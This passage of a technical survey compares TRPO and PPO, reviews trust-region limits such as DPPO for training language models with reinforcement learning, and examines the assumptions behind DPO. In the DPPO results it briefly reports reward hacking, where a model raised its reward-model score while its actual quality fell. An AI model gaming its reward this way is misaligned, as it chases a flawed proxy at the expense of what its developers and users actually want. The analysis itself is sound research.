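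The extras also affected the divergence. It tended to rise throughout training without them, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. PPO therefore stayed near its old policy partly because of its learning rate and other settings, and different settings can give a different result. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO's divergence ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 and clipping affected 40 to 64 percent of the ratios, while TRPO's divergence stayed below its limit of 0.01 on the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends tracking the divergence because a policy can change destructively even with clipping.

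### Why other comparisons disagree

Tomar and colleagues got a much more favourable result for TRPO. They trained TRPO and PPO for 10 million steps on six tasks, with five runs each. The basic versions had no extras, while the full versions had five, plus generalised advantage estimation, which reduces noise by blending short-term and long-term estimates of an action's advantage.

| Task | TRPO, basic | PPO, basic | TRPO, full | PPO, full |
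|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2382 | 1281 | 1979 | 2051 |
| Walker2d | 2454 | 424 | 4473 | 1490 |
| HalfCheetah | 1726 | 617 | 3751 | 2041 |
| Ant | 1716 | −40 | 4682 | 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 | 448 | 4414 | 529 |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,408 | 96,068 | 149,847 | 97,223 |

TRPO outperformed PPO in every comparison except two. On Hopper, the full version of PPO was slightly ahead of the full version of TRPO, and on Humanoid, the basic versions tied.

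The length of training explains part of the disagreement with earlier studies. On Ant, both full versions scored about 1,000 after a million steps. PPO then fell to 59, while TRPO kept improving and reached 4,682. Stopping at a million steps, as Schulman's group did in 2017, would have made the two methods look tied on Ant.

PPO's decline may be due as much to its settings as to its objective. Tomar and colleagues used the settings from the 2017 paper, which suited runs a tenth as long, and didn't tune them for each task. In a run ten times as long, a learning rate that falls steadily to zero stays near its starting value for ten times as many steps. On Walker2d, Tomar and colleagues' full version of PPO scored less than half as much as the version Engstrom and colleagues had tuned. The experiments are good evidence that TRPO is more robust to untuned settings, but they don't show how a well-tuned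 PPO would perform over 10 million steps.

The same study also offers some support for methods derived from theory. Its own method is based on mirror descent, a way of optimising with a chosen measure of distance, and takes several gradient steps on an objective with a KL penalty. The full version beat PPO on all six tasks and TRPO on all but Humanoid. This suggests that the KL penalties in the 2017 paper did poorly because of how they were applied. Tomar and colleagues used all the data for each gradient step instead of small batches, and they changed the strength of the penalty on a fixed schedule.

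Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) recommended PPO's objective in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* after training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots and varying more than 50 design choices. Of the six objectives they compared, PPO's was the best on four robots and among the best on the fifth. When they chose the best values for the settings specific to each objective, PPO still led on the two hardest robots.

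But TRPO wasn't one of the six. The other five were two simpler methods that don't limit how far the policy moves and three that weight actions by their advantages. The study therefore doesn't contradict Tomar's result. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained agents for only 1 or 2 million steps and averaged each agent's score over the whole run, which favours fast learning and would hide much of a late collapse. They kept most other settings close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO, and they said they weren't trying to show that any objective was better in general.

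The large study agrees closely with Engstrom and colleagues about PPO's undocumented details. Starting with much smaller weights in the policy's last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. Normalising the observations was crucial on four of the five robots, and tanh was the best activation. Lowering the learning rate during training usually helped only a little, and clipping the updates to the value network made results worse. Some of these details were important, and at least one was a mistake that people copied.

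PPO does beat TRPO in some recent work. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) tested a version of PPO on problems where a model builds objects such as molecules piece by piece. This version learned faster than TRPO, both when TRPO used settings published by other researchers and when it used the same advantage estimates as PPO. The setting for those shared estimates came from the PPO version and may not have been the best one for TRPO. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from results on simulated robots.

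Engstrom and colleagues' study is the most useful of these for comparing the two update rules, because they tuned both and trained far more agents per estimate than Tomar and colleagues did. The study's results don't support the belief that PPO's objective leads to more reward than TRPO's.

### A guarantee for PPO after the fact

Theorists later found a justification for PPO. *Mirror Learning* (2022) notes that PPO stabilises training on a wide variety of tasks even though it breaks the central principle of trust region methods by not limiting the size of an update. The paper describes a family of methods that maximise the expected advantage minus a "drift", a penalty for moving away from the old policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that PPO's clipped objective belongs to this family. The objective therefore has a guarantee of steady improvement,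 even though it defines no formal trust region.

This guarantee has a gap much like TRPO's. It assumes that each update maximises the objective exactly, using exact advantages, but PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps with noisy estimates. The guarantee also covers so many penalties that it doesn't show which will work best. If TRPO's theoretical penalty and PPO's clipping both guarantee improvement under ideal conditions, the guarantee isn't a reason to prefer either.

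### Reasons to switch besides reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO as the default for large-scale reinforcement learning. People had good reasons to choose PPO over TRPO even if its objective didn't lead to higher reward.

PPO's computational advantage over TRPO is less clear for small networks, though writers often name it first when explaining why PPO replaced TRPO. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, says that TRPO's second-order calculations require a lot of computation and that researchers wanted something more efficient. Each round of TRPO's conjugate gradient method takes about as much computation as a gradient, but Schulman and colleagues found in 2015 that a tenth of the data was enough for these rounds, so ten rounds take about as much computation as one full gradient. Engstrom and colleagues used these same settings, so each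 of their TRPO policy updates took roughly the work of two passes over the data, plus the line search, while their PPO made ten passes.

PPO's simplicity is a stronger reason. A programmer can turn a basic policy gradient program into PPO by changing a few lines, and can train the network with Adam like any other. TRPO needs special code for its Fisher matrix calculations and line search. Tomar and colleagues, whose results favoured TRPO, still reported that the line search fits poorly into standard machine learning software and makes the method hard to scale.

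TRPO also doesn't work with two common network designs, according to the 2017 paper. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The same policy then gives different probabilities each time, so it's hard to tell how much of a measured change came from the update. The other is a single network that both chooses actions and predicts rewards. Improving the predictions changes the shared parameters and can move the policy past the limit that TRPO has just enforced. PPO can train such a network by adding the prediction error to its objective. This flexibility became more valuable as networks grew. The policies trained with TRPO for Atari games in 2015 had 33,500 parameters, while language models later trained with PPO had billions.

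None of these reasons is an objection to limiting the KL divergence itself. In *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*, Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023) enforced a limit on every update without TRPO's second-order calculations. Their method trains with a KL penalty, then takes a few extra gradient steps if the policy has moved too far, adding less than 5 percent to the total number of steps. It works with many kinds of network and is easy to program, so it avoids TRPO's main practical drawbacks. But its scores were only competitive with those of other trust region methods, so people with a well-tuned PPO implementation had little reason to switch.

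## Does a stricter trust region help when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Companies now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve mathematics and programming problems, usually with some version of PPO's clipping. In 2026 several research groups argued that clipping is poorly suited to language models and replaced it with limits closer to the trust region in TRPO's theory. The new limits usually beat clipping in the groups' own tests, although they often allow larger changes than clipping does.

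### What changes with language models

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, most of which have tiny probabilities. A response can be thousands of tokens long, and the reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers usually don't discount this reward, so γ is 1. This makes TRPO's bound useless, because its penalty has (1 − γ)² in the denominator and becomes infinite.

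Training also uses two copies of the model, one in a sampler that generates responses quickly and one in a trainer that calculates the gradients. Both copies have the same parameters, but the two programs round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they give the same token different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0 for a few extreme tokens, with one program giving a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

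The trainer therefore learns from responses sampled from a policy slightly different from its own. The gap widens when the trainer makes several updates with one batch of responses. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the part of the gap caused by updating the policy grows with the update, while the numerical part stays roughly constant.

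*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to shrink the numerical part: number formats with finer rounding, identical low-level code in both programs, and routing replay. Routing replay is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. It makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of parameters.

### GRPO and its variants

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the network that predicts rewards. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an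 advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

Three well-known variants change the clipping:

- DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to about 1.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.
- GSPO clips one ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token.
- CISPO caps the weight that a token's ratio can give it, but never removes the token's gradient.

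### The one-sample criticism

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argued that clipping is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. Trust region theory limits the divergence between the old and new distributions over all tokens. One measure of divergence is total variation (TV), half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It also equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy, where r is a token's new probability divided by its old one. PPO and GRPO check |r − 1| only for the sampled token, so they estimate this average from a single sample.

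That estimate depends heavily on the token's initial probability. With a clipping range of 0.2, if a token with a positive advantage goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2, so clipping removes its gradient even though its probability has changed by only 0.001. If a token with a negative advantage goes from 0.90 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.89, which is within the range, even though its probability has changed by 100 times as much.

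Clipping can therefore slow learning about rare tokens. If each batch raised a token's probability exactly to the limit, the probability would take 35 batches to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, or 26 with DAPO's higher limit. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens GRPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often mark a step in reasoning.

They also tested the explanation directly by switching off clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits for these tokens worked best. Removing only the upper limit helped little, while removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs became less varied.

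### A limit on the change in probability

Qi and colleagues' replacement, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), drops a token's gradient if the divergence already exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. Calculating the full divergence takes too much memory, so the main version treats each choice as having only two outcomes, the sampled token or any other token. The TV divergence is then the change in the sampled token's probability. Another version uses the KL divergence between the same two outcomes.

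With the thresholds that Qi and colleagues used most, the gradient stops at these probabilities:

| Old probability and direction | Clipping, range 0.2 | DPPO, TV limit of 0.2 | DPPO, KL limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, rising | 0.0012 | 0.201 | 0.054 |
| 0.90, falling | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.99, falling | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The TV version is much looser than clipping for rare tokens and hardly differs for common ones. Clipping lets a probability fall by up to a fifth of its old value, which is never more than 0.2, so a TV limit of 0.2 lets every token fall at least as far. Qi and colleagues give a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as an example of a harmful update that clipping misses, but a TV limit of 0.2 misses it too. The KL version catches it, and is stricter than clipping for tokens that were already very likely.

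The two-outcome versions still depend on which token the model sampled. If that token's probability stays at 0.2 while two others go from 0.4 each to 0.7 and 0.1, the two-outcome divergence is zero, but the true TV divergence is 0.3. Qi and colleagues tried a more faithful version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens, and it performed about the same. DPPO's advantage therefore probably comes from no longer judging rare tokens by their ratios, and a more accurate estimate of the divergence seems to add little.

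DPPO has a theorem behind it as well. For responses of up to T tokens with no discount, Qi and colleagues proved that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + L − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

J is the expected reward, L is the estimated gain, ξ is the largest possible reward and D is the largest TV divergence at any point in a response. With rewards of 0 or 1, 10,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.2, the penalty is about 8 million, although the reward can't fall by more than 1. A second bound uses the average divergence and suits long responses better, but at this length its penalty still exceeds 1 once the average passes 0.000025 per token. As with TRPO, the theorem is useful for choosing what to limit, but it provides no useful guarantee at the settings people use.

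### How DPPO performed

Qi and colleagues first tested stability by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should end up solving close to 100 percent of them. DPPO did, while CISPO and another method with no limit on policy changes collapsed as the gap between sampler and trainer grew.

The probabilities from which changes are measured mattered as much as the rule for limiting those changes. Many open-source programs recalculate the old probabilities with the trainer and measure changes from those, which hides the numerical gap between the trainer and the sampler. When Qi and colleagues did this, training collapsed with both clipping and DPPO. This result supports the theory, because the bound concerns the sampler's policy, which generated the responses. Skipping the recalculation also reduces the computation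 needed for training by about 25 percent.

Very few updates caused the instability. Starting from the unstable method with no limit, Qi and colleagues blocked updates only to tokens that were in bad responses and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5 percent of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. In this test, a limit far looser than ordinary clipping was therefore enough, as long as it was measured from the sampler's probabilities.

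The main experiments used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five set-ups. Four used Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters: the base model with routing replay, the base model without it, the base model with LoRA (a training method that needs fewer computing resources), and a version already trained to reason. The fifth used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The baselines were CISPO and GRPO with a raised upper limit, both of which measured changes from the sampler's probabilities. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished higher in all five set-ups. GRPO collapsed on the reasoning model, and CISPO collapsed on the base model without routing replay. DPPO without routing replay also beat the baselines that used it.

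The methods shared a learning rate within each set-up, and GRPO's clipping range came from another group's paper, so the tuning wasn't fully equal. But when Qi and colleagues varied the thresholds on the 30-billion-parameter base model, every DPPO setting they tried beat every GRPO setting, and DPPO's results varied less. A badly chosen clipping range is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

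DPPO also did better when the reward came from a model of human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, its length-adjusted win rate was 80.9 percent at step 150, compared with 77.1 for GRPO at the same step and 59.4 before training. DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70 by step 450, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. A better optimiser can't correct a flawed reward and may exploit its flaws sooner.

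### Later proposals

Other groups soon derived their own limits, some of which were nearly the same rule. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest and lowest probability that each token can reach without exceeding a limit on the divergence. With a KL limit of 0.1, a token with probability 0.08 can rise to about 0.25, while clipping at 0.2 stops it at 0.096. For KL divergence, *BandPO*'s formula gives the same boundary as DPPO's two-outcome version.

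In *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that limiting a common estimate of the KL divergence, r − 1 − ln r, is equivalent to clipping r with an upper limit farther from 1 than the lower limit. For example, if the lower limit is 0.8, the upper one is about 1.23. This gives a reason for the asymmetric limits that DAPO already used, but the range is the same for every token, so the probabilities of rare tokens can still rise only a little.

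In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues, who include several of DPPO's inventors, replaced DPPO's sudden cut-off with a gradual one. With a limit of 0.2, a token that has moved by 0.1 in the direction of the update keeps half its gradient. One that has moved by 0.3 gets a half-strength gradient in the opposite direction, which pulls it back. They report more stable and efficient training than with earlier methods.

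*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position in a response. Qi and colleagues' own proof for DPPO supports the objection, because it weights a change at one position in proportion to the number of tokens still to come, which means the limit should be tighter near the beginning. *EPIC* (2026) also takes earlier tokens into account, by clipping a ratio for the whole response so far.

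### Evidence from other groups

Most of these gains come from experiments that the inventors ran themselves. One partly independent test of DPPO is by Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, who were promoting a rival method and had no reason to flatter it. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with each method and averaged its scores on four mathematics and four programming benchmarks:

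| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Cai and colleagues' best method | 41.5 | 59.7 |

DPPO scores much higher than GRPO on mathematics, but raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, gives more than half of that gain. On programming, DPPO improves little on GRPO and scores slightly below DAPO. Small differences in this table may not mean much. Cai and colleagues also tested another TV rule that, by their formulas, differs from DPPO only by a factor of two in the threshold. It scored 2.7 points lower than DPPO on mathematics and 1.1 points higher on programming.

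Their own method's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because they tried 12 combinations of divergence and estimate and highlighted the one that scored best on these same benchmarks. They proved that a sufficiently small limit guarantees improvement for a whole family of divergences, so they couldn't have used the theorem to choose among them.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest independent study, though it came before DPPO. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate its ceiling, the highest success rate it would eventually reach. CISPO and GSPO had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO in the initial comparison. But when the researchers replaced CISPO with DAPO's clipping in their complete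 recipe, the ceiling stayed about the same and training only became less efficient. CISPO was also much less sensitive to its settings, whereas changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed the ceiling.

One of the biggest improvements in the study came from calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both the sampler and the trainer. This raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02. As with PPO's code-level optimisations, an implementation detail mattered as much as the choice of objective. The change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, but it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

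Khatri and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' conclusion that a trust region is essential. CISPO has no trust region, yet Khatri and colleagues trained with it for 100,000 GPU-hours without instability. The most likely explanation is that the gap between sampler and trainer differed. Khatri and colleagues had reduced it with 32-bit numbers, while Qi and colleagues ran their stability test in a coarser 16-bit format to expose weaknesses. Running DPPO inside Khatri and colleagues' recipe would show how much DPPO adds when the gap is already small.

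Smaller studies also disagree about whether a limit is necessary. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed both clipping and ratios from GRPO, and found that training stayed stable and the simpler method won on 17 of 27 tasks. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), the basic policy gradient method REINFORCE was more accurate than PPO and GRPO at training models to search for information. But *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the ratio did no harm, while removing the trust region could make training collapse. It also found that clipping has no effect if the trainer recalculates the old probabilities and makes only one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1. GRPO failed in this setting, but the paper's own limit, which doesn't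 use ratios, kept training stable.

Most published recipes still use ratios. Khatri and colleagues compared their own recipe with four others, from DeepSeek, Qwen2.5, Magistral and MiniMax-M1, which used GRPO, DAPO or CISPO. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which describes a small model for reading text in images, uses IcePop, a method that discards tokens whose trainer-to-sampler ratio falls outside a fixed range. DPPO is so recent that this is only weak evidence against it. Teams that have already reduced the numerical gap may also gain less from switching, since clipping and CISPO failed most clearly where that gap was large or hidden.

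## Does the derivation of DPO hold for real language models?

A program can't easily check whether a reply is helpful or polite, so companies train language models for these qualities on people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard way was to train a second model to predict the choices, then use PPO to train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a single loss that replaces both stages. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leads to exactly the same policy as the two stages if the assumptions of the derivation hold, but real language models don't meet all of them.

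### Training in two stages

Two-stage training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good responses. This model, the reference policy π_ref, writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one.

In the first stage, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number r. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

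P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

In the second stage, PPO or a similar method trains the language model's policy π to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The second, scaled by β, penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. PPO's clipping, by contrast, compares the policy with its own recent version rather than a fixed starting point.

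### The derivation

Rafailov and colleagues started from the second stage's objective. For a single prompt, it is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define a new policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

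With this definition, the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The multipliers are e² = 7.39 and 1, so Z is 4.19 and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

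The next step turns the formula around, to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The first term is the implicit reward. In the example, it is 0.28 for the better response and −0.72 for the worse one. Adding β ln Z, which is 0.72, recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

Nobody could calculate Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and replaced π* with the policy they wanted to train. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

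−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Minimising this loss takes only ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset. Each update raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's weight is the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit rewards, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 once the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight could make the model degenerate.

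### What the derivation assumes

The equivalence with two-stage training depends on three main assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward.
- The model can represent any probability distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues state this in an appendix, where they assume "a general non-parametric policy class".
- The data cover the responses that matter, with enough comparisons to pin down their rewards.

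The Bradley-Terry model fails if preferences are circular. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can match their choices. With equally strong preferences and equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so training doesn't change the policy. The model also fails if everyone prefers A to B, because only an infinite gap in reward gives a probability of 100 percent. DPO then keeps pushing B's probability towards zero, however large β is.

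Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what DPO converges to without the Bradley-Terry assumption. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other, DPO multiplies a response's reference probability by

(frequency among chosen responses / frequency among rejected responses)^(1/β)

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gets a multiplier of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The result therefore depends on which responses the dataset's builders decided to compare, as well as on what people prefer.

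The usual reward model in two-stage training relies on the same preference formula as DPO, so a flaw in that formula isn't a reason to choose two-stage training over DPO. The other two assumptions do affect the two methods differently.

### A model that can't represent the best policy

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows with a very small example how this can mislead DPO.

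Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is best. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start, θ is 0, so each response has probability one third. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and no value of θ can make both more likely than response 3.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and that β is 1. People prefer response 1 in 73 percent of these comparisons. The gap between the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 3 is βθ, so DPO matches the data by setting θ to 1. As a side effect, the best response's probability falls from 33 to 9 percent. The table shows where each method ends up, calculated from Gopalan and colleagues' formulas:

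| Training | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Two-stage training with the true rewards | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons and a perfectly minimised loss. The imbalance doesn't have to be extreme either, since the same formulas imply that DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once comparisons between responses 1 and 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as those for each of the other pairs.

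Two-stage training avoids the problem because its reward model doesn't have to be a policy. As long as some comparisons include response 2, enough data will determine all three rewards, whatever the balance of comparisons. The second stage then searches for the best policy the model can represent. Gopalan and colleagues showed that when β is large, this stage amounts to a single natural gradient step of size 1/β from the reference policy.

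Experiments with a real language model gave results consistent with those from the much simpler one-parameter model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best policy, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. They then trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, to give harmless answers, using another model's score as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the network's layers, two-stage training did better than an online version of DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the model's new responses. Freezing half the layers is a severe restriction, so the experiment can't show how much the problem matters when developers train every layer of a much larger model.

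### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. Without a restriction, these numbers could fit all the choices by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalizes adjustments that would change the policy two-stage training leads to, at least for large β.

In the three-response example, the slope of the expected reward at the starting policy is (r₁ − r₂)/3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2 doesn't change this slope, so AuxDPO allows it. With θ = −0.5, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, apart from a constant that cancels. Adding 1.5 to the first two gives 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards. AuxDPO can therefore fit every comparison exactly, so the balance between them no longer matters. The resulting policy has an expected reward of 1.20,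 which is better than DPO's. It is below the 1.42 of two-stage training because the derivation assumes a large β, and here β is only 1. Rafailov and colleagues' default β was 0.1, so the approximation may be poor in ordinary use.

AuxDPO nevertheless did well in tests on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, started at 25.4 percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in subjects from law to chemistry. After training on a general preference dataset, it reached 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. When the training comparisons were built from MMLU-Pro itself, it reached 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. RewardBench 2 here measured how often a model gave the better of two responses a higher probability. Training the smallest model on the general dataset with DPO lowered its accuracy on this test by 8 percent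 of its starting value, while AuxDPO raised it by 18 percent.

These gains are large, but they don't confirm the explanation. Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO on these tests only with DPO and two DPO variants, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap with two-stage training. AuxDPO also has two extra numbers for every pair of responses, which might help in other ways, such as by compensating for mistakes in individual labels.

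### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, people like them equally, and a third response never appears. A new policy that gives the first two a probability of 0.05 each and the third 0.9 has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, because both implicit rewards have fallen by the same amount and the difference between them is still zero.

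Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, showed that DPO can fail even if each implicit reward, and not just the difference between them, is almost correct. In the same example, with β = 0.1 and true rewards of zero, an error of −0.01 in each implicit reward lowers the probability of each of the first two responses from 0.5 to 0.452. The remaining 0.095 goes to the third response, which had a probability of zero under the reference policy, so the KL divergence that DPO was supposed to limit is infinite.

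Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, meaning that no policy can give a response more than some fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. Two-stage training needs this only for policies close to the reference policy, because it generates new responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 2R/β.

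A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the divergence is never infinite. But a response with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰ will never appear in a dataset, and the guarantee for DPO is useless when the fixed multiple is as large as 10⁵⁰.

To test the explanation, Song and colleagues added the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, estimates the KL divergence from unlabeled responses that the model generates during training. When a model with 2.8 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. This is good evidence that some of DPO's weakness comes from not checking the model's own outputs. HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

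Song and colleagues also proved that global coverage is enough for DPO to succeed, provided the implicit rewards are accurate for typical responses from the reference policy. The three-response example has global coverage, since every response started with a probability of one third, but its one-parameter model can't make the implicit rewards accurate enough, so the proof doesn't apply to it. DPO therefore needs a flexible enough model as well as good coverage.

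Pan and colleagues proved that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response isn't in the data. That can't be generally true of neural networks, because they use the same parameters for all responses, but the loss gives no direct signal about whether an unseen response should become more or less likely.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can also make the responses that people chose less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log probability of −10. After training, the chosen response's log probability is −12 and the rejected one's is −20. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −1.0, so the chosen response's reward is higher by 0.8 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37. But the chosen response is now about 7 times less likely, and the probability taken from both responses has moved to other responses.

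Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse. To find out which responses gain probability, they trained three models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

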